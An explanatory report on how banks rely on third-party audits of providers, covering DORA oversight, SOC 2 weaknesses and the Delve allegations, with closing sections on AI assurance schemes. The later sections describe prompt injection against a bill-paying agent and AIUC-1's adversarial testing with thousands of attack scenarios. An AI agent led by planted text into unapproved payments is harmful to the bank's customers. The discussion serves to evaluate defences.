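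Nobody appears to publish figures on how often customers use their audit rights, alone or in groups. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, a law-firm briefing, describes the new oversight of critical providers as already changing negotiations over audit and access rights. That is evidence about what contracts contain, but a bank may never use an audit clause it has negotiated.

Incident figures suggest that a typical firm could rarely use an audit right that applied only after a major incident. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per financial firm. Third-party providers caused about 29% of them. On those averages, a firm would have an incident caused by a provider about once every 19 years (1 ÷ (0.18 × 0.29)), though a large bank would have more, and a single failure at a provider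 can lead many firms to report incidents. Only about 10% of the incidents concerned cybersecurity, so an audit program limited to security controls such as passwords would miss most of what goes wrong.

### Supervisors who inspect the provider

DORA also lets EU authorities directly examine providers that the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate as critical. The ESAs consider how much a provider's failure would damage financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. One of the ESAs then becomes the designated provider's Lead Overseer.

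The Lead Overseer assesses how the provider manages the risks it poses to financial firms. The assessment covers the security of the provider's services and buildings, its recovery plans, its handling of incidents and its own audits. Each year the Lead Overseer draws up an oversight plan, and the provider may comment on the draft within 15 days. The Lead Overseer can demand documents, carry out investigations and inspections, and issue recommendations, for example on software updates or subcontracting. It can then require the provider to report on what it has done.

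If the provider withholds documents or obstructs an inspection, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a provider with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, the penalty could reach €2 million a day and about €365 million over six months, which is roughly half a percent of its annual turnover.

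The penalty does not apply to a provider that cooperates with the inspection but rejects the recommendations. In that case, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That would put more pressure on the provider than the penalty, but it would also harm firms that depend on the service, so supervisors would presumably be reluctant to do it.

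The Lead Overseer's powers are weaker outside the EU. Financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The Lead Overseer may inspect premises abroad only if it can't get what it needs from the subsidiary or other premises in the EU, the provider consents, and the foreign authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list of critical providers includes some EU subsidiaries.

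Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes a non-binding memorandum between the ESAs and UK regulators that sets out the procedure for inspections in Britain. The ESAs will typically give the UK regulators three to six weeks' notice. The provider must still consent, so a critical provider could refuse an inspection of its London office without the penalty it would face for refusing one in Dublin.

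The ESAs made their first designations, covering 19 providers, and published the list on November 18, 2025, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The European Banking Authority (EBA) became Lead Overseer for all of them. By the end of that year, the ESAs had begun formal contact with the providers, drafted plans for 2026 and set up the joint teams that carry out examinations. They do not appear to have published any findings from the 2026 work, so it is too early to judge whether the system improves security.

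The 2025 list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the bank's provider is on the list, the Lead Overseer can inspect its EU premises even when the bank cannot. But the Lead Overseer decides what to examine, and may never check how the provider closes engineers' accounts. The bank also keeps its own duties under DORA, so it could not justify skipping an audit to its supervisor by citing the EBA's oversight of the provider.

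### Services other than IT

Until DORA, the main EU text on outsourcing by banks was the EBA's 2019 guidelines. They covered both IT and other services, and in them the EBA already told banks not to rely solely on third-party reports over time for critical functions. In July 2025 the EBA (2025) proposed a revision limited to non-ICT services, and it published the final version on September 18, 2026. The cloud service and the AI assistant therefore fall under DORA. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) lists audit rights among the contract terms in the new guidelines, which allow two years to update existing contracts for critical functions.

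The new guidelines are not yet in force. In late November, Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) reported that the EBA still had to translate them into all the EU's official languages before setting the date they take effect. The 2019 guidelines will not lapse until that date. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* finds that much of the detail carries over. It also says that the new text covers services a bank would never have performed itself and requires certain contract terms even for non-critical functions.

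Payroll can be hard to classify as an ICT or non-ICT service. A bank that rents software and runs the payroll itself is buying an ICT service, but if it hires a bureau whose staff calculate salaries, answer employees' questions and send out payslips through a website, the service is only partly ICT. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* called the separation in the draft "practically unmanageable" and criticized making banks alone responsible for getting it right. For a critical function, the bank can avoid most of the problem by negotiating the stricter DORA terms for the whole contract. The bureau could then not refuse an audit visit on the grounds that its work was mostly clerical.

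### Guidance in the United States

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. The guidance describes practices for banks to consider, in proportion to the risk of each relationship. It does not have the force of law and, unlike DORA, does not require an audit clause.

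The guidance treats audit rights as an important part of a contract. It suggests that the contract specify which reports the bank will receive, such as SOC reports, and how often. The contract may also reserve the bank's right to conduct its own audits or hire an independent party to do so. During due diligence, a bank should consider whether the SOC reports contain enough information to assess the risk, or whether it needs a further assessment or audit. The regulators mention checking whether a report covers the controls of subcontractors that support the service, because a report with a carve-out leaves those controls out.

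Suppose a US bank holds the clean SOC 2 report and its provider refuses the visit. The bank can enforce an audit right if it negotiated one in the contract, but the guidance does not create one. Without that right, the bank must decide whether the report is sufficient for this service. It might be sufficient for the assistant but not for the payments system. If the report is insufficient, the bank should, under the guidance, understand the limits of the contract and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also benefit from negotiating jointly with other banks. A bank that files the report without doing any of this could face criticism from its examiners, who may ask how it reached its decision.

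Those examiners may be able to enter places the bank cannot. The federal Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine certain services that a provider performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. As in Europe, the regulators choose what to examine, so the bank cannot send them to check a specific item such as one engineer's password.

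## How attestation fails

A customer can have a clean SOC 2 report on a provider and still lose its data, and the remedy depends on the reason. The report may be accurate but leave out the system, period or duty where the failure occurred. The auditor may have tested carelessly, or the report may be false and include results for tests that nobody performed. A customer that reads only the auditor's opinion can't tell which of these happened.

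### An accurate report and a breach outside it

On March 22 and 23, 2019, an intruder copied credit card applications that the US bank Capital One kept in storage it rented from AWS. The bank estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. AWS had current SOC reports at the time.

An FBI agent described the method in a complaint filed in federal court in Seattle that July. A misconfigured firewall let the intruder send commands to one of the bank's cloud servers. One command gave her the credentials for the firewall's role, a kind of account for software. She then used the role to list the bank's storage folders and copy their contents. She had once worked for AWS, but nothing in the complaint suggests that she used a password left over from that job.

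Under AWS's "shared responsibility" model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall's settings and the role's permissions. No test of AWS's controls would have shown that the firewall was open or that the role could read millions of applications. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, AWS blamed the misconfiguration and permissions that were probably broader than the bank had intended. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for moving to the cloud without an effective risk assessment. In its order, the regulator also found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses.

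The controls that failed were therefore complementary user entity controls. Sending the bank's own auditors to AWS would not have helped either, because they needed to examine the bank.

AWS's share of the blame is disputed. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company because an AWS service had given out the role's credentials in response to a request relayed through the server. They argued that AWS knew of this kind of attack and that its rivals had added a safeguard. AWS rejected the accusation, but in November 2019 it released a version of the service that is harder to exploit this way. A SOC 2 report would not have settled the dispute, because a provider can meet its own commitments even when its competitors have already improved on its design.

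An accurate report can also be out of date, for example if an engineer at the provider switched off the second login step after the period the report covers.

### Reports in weeks or hours

Poor testing is harder to document because the evidence is in the auditor's files. In February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warned about tool vendors in the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. These vendors, of which there are now dozens, sell software for preparing for a SOC 2 examination and often refer the customer to an accounting firm.

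The software can improve an examination by letting the auditor collect evidence directly from the provider's systems, instead of relying on screenshots that the provider picked. But some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours, and some of their marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. The working group's members fear that a few firms with few examiners are signing most of these reports.

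For a given staff, the more reports a firm signs, the less time its examiners have for each. In an invented example, a firm has ten examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it signs 2,000 reports in that time. That leaves nine hours per report to plan the work, test the controls and write up the results. An examiner could ask a manager in that time whether the company closes departing engineers' accounts, but could hardly compare two sets of records for that control and dozens of others.

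Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman and a member of the working group, said that any five reports from such a firm would be the same apart from the client's logo. He and the other critics work for firms that compete with the cheap ones, and Sean Linton, who chairs the group, spoke of "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized firms. The article gives no count of bad reports, but anyone with five reports from one of the cheap firms can check O'Brien's claim. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, which is probably true for a young company that could not afford a traditional examination.

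*SOC engagements* (Journal of Accountancy, April 2026) described contract terms that could compromise an auditor's independence. For example, a vendor might supply most of the auditor's clients, fix the deadline regardless of how much evidence the auditor needs, or sell the examination as part of a package and set the fee. Some terms make the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. Others forbid the two companies to disparage each other, which could stop the auditor from telling a client that the vendor's tool is faulty. If no safeguard reduces the threat enough, the auditor must turn down the work.

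Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an earlier alert in which the AICPA noted that some vendors' websites listed audit providers that did not appear to be licensed accounting firms.

Guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, followed in May. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers often cannot detect the problem from a single SOC 2 file. A reviewer who finds implausibly short timelines should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not tailor its work to each client. If the work falls materially short of the standards, the reviewer will probably classify it as "nonconforming", and the firm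 may have to change its quality system or have an outsider review its completed work.

Comparing five files works well against a firm that uses one template for every report, since any two files will match, but less well against a firm that uses a template for only some of them. If half of a large firm's reports come from a template and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting at least two templated reports to compare is about 81%. If only a tenth come from a template, the chance is about 8%. Reviewers aim for the riskier engagements, which should improve those odds.

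From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices and advise them on which engagements to select. The AICPA is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating firms a badge. It does not appear to have announced any sanction against a firm for templated SOC 2 work.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a tool vendor that two MIT students left university to build in 2023. By 2025 investors valued it at $300 million, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2026). In March 2026 the pseudonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), who claimed to work for a former client, accused the company of producing fake reports. DeepDelver's *Delve* drew on a spreadsheet of links to clients' reports that had been publicly accessible.

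DeepDelver counted 575 files from the leak, 494 of them SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The 259 Type 2 reports allegedly contained identical test procedures and results. In every one, the auditor's section recorded that four controls could not be tested because the triggering event had not occurred. For three of them, that event was a client reporting a security incident, changing its key personnel or losing a customer. The fourth control was cyber insurance, and the reason given was again the absence of incidents.

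DeepDelver also described drafts that contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had supplied a company description or a signature. Clients could allegedly accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. DeepDelver is not a disinterested source, because DeepDelver's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet about them while selling to large customers.

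Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied all this. The company said it gives auditors access to evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It said the overlapping language was a normal result of standard control sets and the board minutes were templates for customers to complete.

The explanation is plausible for much of the text. Two companies that adopt the same password policy will describe it in the same words, and accounting firms reuse their own wording too. It is less convincing for the test results. If each of the 259 companies had a 95% chance of keeping all its key people in place throughout the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95^259, or less than two in a million. Even at 99% per company, it would be only about 7%. The identical results are therefore very unlikely to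 have come from 259 separate tests.

The text in the leaked drafts might, however, be a placeholder. Delve's chief executive told clients in December that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports. Customers received genuine reports if the auditors later did the tests and replaced the text, but not if they signed the drafts unchanged. An investigator could find out by comparing the drafts with the signed versions and checking the auditors' files for evidence of testing. The leaked drafts are consistent with DeepDelver's assertion that the auditors simply signed, but do not prove it.

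Delve's second answer, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more conciliatory. Kaushik apologized to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits and stopped all automation that interacted with audit work. It also removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, although its first answer had described its auditors as established firms. Kaushik did not admit that any report was false, and he accused the source of buying Delve's service under false pretenses and stealing the data for a smear campaign. If true, this would explain how the files got out, but it would not show whether auditors had tested the controls.

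The auditors' role is also in dispute. DeepDelver claimed that more than 99% of Delve's clients had recently used one of two audit firms. According to Development Corporate, a business blog, one of those firms, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

No court, licensing board or AICPA body appears to have published a conclusion on the matter. The Tech reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had quietly dropped it, but an investor's decision is not a finding of fraud. In early June the AICPA said on its ethics page that it was "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards or avoided peer review, and to refer those without a license to state boards.

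Even if every allegation is true, a customer who read one of the reports carefully might have found nothing wrong, because a small software company can easily go three months without losing a customer or having a security incident. Such a record becomes suspicious only when it appears in many reports, and confidentiality terms keep most readers from comparing them. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to be curious about "zero incidents" across dozens of organizations, but few customers receive dozens of reports by the same auditor.

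### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Careless and false reports both arise because the provider chooses and pays the auditor and can switch firms the next year, while the customers who rely on the report have no say. Although a provider that wants to learn about its weaknesses will hire a demanding firm, one that only needs a report to close a sale has reason to choose an auditor that is quick, cheap and unlikely to find much.

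Tool vendors are another buyer with the same preference. DeepDelver's company was allegedly quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. If all $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the auditors. DeepDelver wrote that the company received only an automated scan.

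It is hard to tell from SOC reports whether this conflict of interest corrupts results, because nobody routinely repeats the tests. The best evidence comes from inspections of factories in India.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. This system closely resembles the SOC arrangement, except that the law required the audit and the regulator read the result.

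The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 kept the existing system. For the plants in the treatment group:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers carried out back-checks, in which they returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again.
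- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the back-checks earned more.

The back-checks also covered some plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

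Auditors working under the new rules, where the plant neither chose nor paid them, were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Firms that audited plants under both the old and new rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

The economists measured emissions themselves at the end of the experiment and found that plants in the treatment group had also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from the regulator seeing true readings because it reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

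The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks, or how much the central fund would achieve on its own. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney. Some security controls, such as closing departed engineers' accounts, are almost as easy to check, as long as the logs still exist. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether management takes risk seriously, because that is a matter of judgment.

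SOC reports also have no equivalent of the Gujarat regulator, which could close a plant. More truthful SOC reports would improve security only if customers read the exceptions and acted on them. Banks might, since their supervisors require them to manage the risk. A start-up's customers might just file the report away, as DeepDelver claims many large companies did.

Rules like Gujarat's could be affordable for SOC 2. Suppose 1,000 providers each pay $50,000 for an examination and contribute another $5,000 to a fund. The fund could pay for a second examination of 100 of them, chosen at random. An auditor who signed 20 reports without testing would have only about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of escaping every back-check. It would be harder to persuade providers to accept random assignment of auditors, because they have good reasons to choose their own, such as an auditor's experience with their technology.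 A compromise would be to draw at random from a list of qualified firms. But no law makes providers obtain a SOC 2 report, and a provider that dislikes the rules could offer its customers some other document.

### Peer review and licensing

Accounting firms that do attestation work normally undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm examines a sample of their engagements. The AICPA requires reviewers to include SOC 1 and SOC 2 examinations in the sample if the firm performs them, along with high-risk work such as audits of employee benefit plans and insured banks.

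In their back-checks, the Gujarat engineers went back to the chimney, while a peer reviewer reads the auditor's file. The reviewer will catch an auditor whose file contains no evidence of testing. But if a provider supplied invented board minutes and the auditor filed them without asking questions, the record may look complete. The reviewed firm also generally chooses and pays its reviewer, which gives the reviewer the same kind of conflict of interest as the auditor. The AICPA's "enhanced oversight" program partly compensates for this by having a specialist recheck some of the reviewer's conclusions.

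State authorities don't always see peer review results in full. In 2025, the committee that oversees peer review of New York's accounting firms still received only limited information from the body that administers reviews for most of those firms, so its staff had to look for other sources (New York State Education Department, 2026). Even so, rule changes allowed the committee to refer significantly more firms for discipline than before. The referrals concerned peer review in general, so the report is not evidence about SOC work.

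Peer review does not reach firms that never enroll in it. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explained that state law reserves SOC examinations for licensed CPAs. People who sign reports without a license are breaking the law, as are licensed CPAs who sign fraudulent reports and have not enrolled in peer review. She said the biggest problem in the market was vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for a CPA who did no work. She thought most SOC reports were sound but gave no figures.

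State boards can suspend or revoke a license, which is a more serious threat than a bad peer review, but they depend heavily on others to bring them cases. *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*, from the boards' national association, NASBA, explains that a federal agency's action against an accountant can be the basis for a board's own case. That works for accountants who audit listed companies or federal benefit programs. No federal agency routinely inspects SOC 2 examinations, so a board will usually hear of a bad one only if a customer, a competitor or a peer reviewer complains. Most tool vendors are not accounting firms and have no license for the boards or the AICPA to take away.

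### Liability to readers

A bank that loses money after relying on a careless report may be unable to recover its losses from the auditor. The provider could sue under its contract with the auditor, but the bank usually has no such contract, and US courts have long limited claims by parties without one.

In the leading case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the auditors were not liable to the lender for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that otherwise a single careless mistake could expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. The court allowed a claim for fraud, which can include giving an opinion without genuinely believing it.

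New York later allowed readers to sue for negligence if the auditor knew about and intended their reliance and had dealt with them in a way that showed this. Many other states follow a broader rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law. That rule covers a limited group of people whom the auditor intends to inform or knows its client will inform.

A SOC 2 report names its intended readers, so under the *Restatement* rule the bank, as an existing customer, could argue that it belonged to the group the auditor wrote for. Under New York's rule it would probably need something more, such as a meeting or correspondence with the auditor. The bank must also prove that better testing would have prevented its loss. If the auditor skipped the test on departing engineers' accounts but the intruder came in through a faulty software update, the claim fails. Even if the intruder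 used one of those accounts, the auditor could argue that a proper sample might have missed it.

If an audit firm signs a report without testing any controls, the law is much more favorable to the bank, because the bank can allege fraud. It would still have difficulty collecting damages. A small firm that signs thousands of cheap reports is unlikely to have enough assets or insurance to compensate the customers of hundreds of providers, and insurers often exclude deliberate fraud.

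### How oversight differs for listed companies

The accounting profession once oversaw auditors of listed companies through peer review, much as it now oversees SOC auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress in 2002 moved oversight of listed companies' auditors to the PCAOB, a regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

| | SOC 2 auditor | Listed company's auditor |
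|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The provider's management | The board's audit committee, made up of independent directors |
| Paid by | The provider | The listed company |
| Inspected by | Another accounting firm, normally every three years | The PCAOB, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for most others |
| Disciplined by | The AICPA and state boards | The PCAOB, the SEC and state boards |

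The company still pays its auditor under this system. But the managers whose figures are audited no longer control the appointment, and the audit firm does not hire a competitor to inspect it. The PCAOB also publishes reports on the firms it inspects, although it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes them within a year.

The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for SOC 2, because no public body inspects a large number of examinations and publishes the results.

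The PCAOB can also impose fines. *Report Looks at Enforcement Activity Against Auditors by the PCAOB* (2025), from the New York State Society of CPAs, describes penalties in the first nine months of 2025. Four foreign affiliates of the largest firms were fined $11.25 million, close to two-thirds of the total, in cases over improper sharing of answers. All but $100,000 of the total was imposed before the PCAOB's chair left in July. A regulator with strong legal powers may thus use them much less after a change of leadership. The lull may not last, since the SEC has now set up an enforcement unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

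Extending the PCAOB's inspections to SOC 2 would presumably require a new law, and providers, and eventually their customers, would pay for the inspections. This may be more oversight than the risk justifies for a small software company's report, but it is easier to justify for the few cloud providers that thousands of banks depend on.

For now, a bank has to do its own checks on the auditor. It can look up the firm's license with the state board and ask the provider for the firm's latest peer review report. It can also ask how many SOC 2 reports the signing partner issued last year and how many people worked on them. If the bank has reports on several of its suppliers from the same firm, it should compare the test results, which takes an hour or two and requires no audit right.

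## What attestation covers at AI service providers

A bank that is satisfied with the auditor also needs to know what the auditor examined. At an AI provider, a SOC 2 examination mostly covers the company and the computers around the model, and it may not cover the model's behavior at all. That omission matters more once an assistant can act. Suppose the bank's assistant, which until now has only answered questions about cards and fees, will also pay bills from customers' accounts. This makes it an agent, an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks. The bank requires an employee to approve any payment over $500.

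### What the auditor tests

Besides customers' data, an AI provider may have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the standing instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation. Anyone who can edit those instructions can change how the assistant treats every customer. A SOC 2 auditor can check who has that access, and whether people who left the company lost it, much as the auditor would for a payroll database.

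For change management, the auditor samples software changes and looks for evidence that someone other than the author tested and approved each one. This works well for the provider's own code but less well for a model it rents. If the model's developer updates it, the assistant may behave differently even though the provider's change log has no new entry. The bank should ask whether the provider treats a new model version as a change and what tests it runs before switching.

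The auditor also checks whether the provider recorded, ranked and resolved its incidents. A stolen password clearly counts as an incident, but if the provider's AI assistant quoted the wrong fee to 3,000 people, the provider may have sent the error to its product team as a quality complaint. The auditor would then find no record of the error in the incident log.

An auditor testing the provider's supplier controls can check whether the provider reads the model developer's SOC 2 report each year. The provider's report would normally carve out the developer's controls, meaning that the provider's auditor doesn't test them.

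These tests do reveal something about how a company builds AI, because a provider that cannot control who edits its code is unlikely to control its model any better. Richard Jackson, who leads EY's work on AI assurance, told the Journal of Accountancy that SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports contain "foundational elements", such as how an organization governs development and whether its developers are competent.

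### What the auditor can leave out

The accounting firm Sensiba warns in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports were not built to independently validate a model's accuracy, governance or bias, or to address how a company oversees its models. Sensiba sells another kind of report that does. The warning overstates the gap in governance, since the common criteria cover board oversight and risk assessment. It is right about accuracy, because a provider can receive a clean opinion on security even if its assistant answers 6,000 of 200,000 questions a month incorrectly, an accuracy rate of 97%.

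The auditor does not have to examine the training data either. If the provider has promised not to train models on the bank's transcripts, the auditor might test that promise in an examination that covers confidentiality or privacy. The examination would not normally establish where the rest of the training data came from or whether it was of good quality.

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, for example because customers begin to ask about a new card. A Type 2 report may not reveal drift, even though it covers a period, because the auditor tests the provider's controls rather than the model's answers. If one of those controls requires a manager to review accuracy every month, the auditor will look for evidence of the reviews and may never compare January's error rate with June's.

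For the bank, the largest omissions from attestation are resistance to manipulation and the actions of agents. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2's scope does not include risks specific to agents. One such risk is prompt injection, the use of planted text to manipulate an agent. An ordinary access test helps little here because the agent logs in with a valid account that the bank approved. The test shows that the agent is allowed to use the payment system, but not what might lead it to do so. The AICPA's October draft would add points of focus on manipulation.

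The largest developers have the standard reports and certificates. OpenAI commissions SOC 2 examinations. Anthropic has a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and in January 2025 it announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Google lists SOC reports and ISO certificates for its cloud services. A bank that builds an assistant on one of these companies' models can use these documents to judge how the developer protects the bank's data. They are much weaker evidence about the assistant itself, because someone other than the developer gave it its instructions, tools and access to an account.

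### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to a company's management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to govern the technology. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura) describes the standard as a structured framework for governing AI responsibly. For an AI agent that can make payments, a certifier would ask whether the provider has identified the risk of an unapproved payment, made someone responsible for it and followed up. The provider can keep its certificate even if the agent has a serious flaw on the day of the audit, as long as the provider has a working process for finding and correcting flaws.

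The advantage of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is that the certifier answers to an outside body and cannot decide alone what a proper audit involves. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited Schellman to issue these certificates (Schellman, 2026). Since July 2025, certifiers have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which is meant to ensure their competence and consistency (ISO, 2025).

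STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that runs a public registry of cloud and AI companies' security controls. The criteria for STAR for AI are in the AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of AI controls. A provider can publish its own assessment, and the registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The bank can read an entry without signing a confidentiality agreement, but it has to check whether anyone other than the provider has verified the entry.

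The Alliance competes with the AICPA for providers that want to reassure customers, so it has an interest in pointing out SOC 2's weaknesses. It is also a partner of the next scheme, AIUC-1. It contributed to that standard and in June 2026 began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its registry.

### Attacking the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for particular agents. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

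The provider first chooses the agent to certify. An audit firm then reviews evidence, which according to Sensiba (2026) includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of prompts written to make it misbehave, and issues the certificate if the agent passes. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter. Mindgard, which sells software for attacking AI systems, says the audit firm runs the tests, but Schellman and Sensiba, which do these audits, both say AIUC runs them.

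Quarterly tests suit AI better than yearly ones because models and attacks change quickly, but customers may not see the results. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published a procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test.

AIUC's library contains more than 5,000 scenarios. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, a customer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.06% of similar attacks would succeed. But Mindgard explains that many scenarios are versions of the same attack, such as one instruction in several languages. If the 5,000 scenarios amounted to only 50 distinct attacks, the limit would rise to about 6%. Both limits also apply only to attacks picked at random from the library, whereas an attacker would keep trying new ones until something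 worked.

Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the standard's controls under safety and society, where the auditor must exercise judgment. Mindgard says the safety area requires adversarial tests. Both can be right if some safety controls need a test and others need only a policy. The bank should therefore ask which tests supported each control it cares about.

The certificate can cover a single agent. CFO Dive reports that KPMG obtained one for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarizes what they know. That certificate is not evidence about any other KPMG agent. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". But when Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced its own certificate, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said auditors could now "confidently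 certify AI agents are safe to deploy". A set of failed attacks does not support so broad a claim.

Fieldguide also has a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The three are useful together to customers because they cover the company's systems, its management of AI and the agent's behavior. Providers will probably want to buy them as a package, since some of the evidence overlaps.

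### The AICPA's joint offering

The AICPA and AIUC announced an AI assurance package on October 19, 2026. The Professions Cloud, a website that reviews AI tools for professionals, describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 in *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The package is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

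The table assumes that in the combined offering each organization keeps its present role, which the pilot could change.

| | Subject | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | How often | Who approves the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over a provider's system | AICPA | CPA firm | Usually yearly | State boards, which license CPAs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | ISO and IEC | Certification body | Yearly visits, with full recertification every three years | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB |
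| STAR for AI | AI controls in the Alliance's catalog | Cloud Security Alliance | The provider, or a certification body | Depends on the route | Nobody for a self-assessment; accreditation bodies for an ISO certificate |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | AIUC | AIUC attacks the agent; an audit firm reviews evidence | Attacks quarterly, audit yearly | AIUC |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | The system and the agent | AICPA and AIUC | CPA firm and AIUC | In pilot | State boards and AIUC |

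The bank will need to know which conclusions the CPA signs, because AIUC, which issues the AIUC-1 certificate, is not an accounting firm. If the package combines the CPA's conclusions and the certificate in one document, a reader could easily assume that the CPA also vouches for the attack tests.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents by attacking them, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, a security researcher whose criticism Zeltser reports, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be too high.

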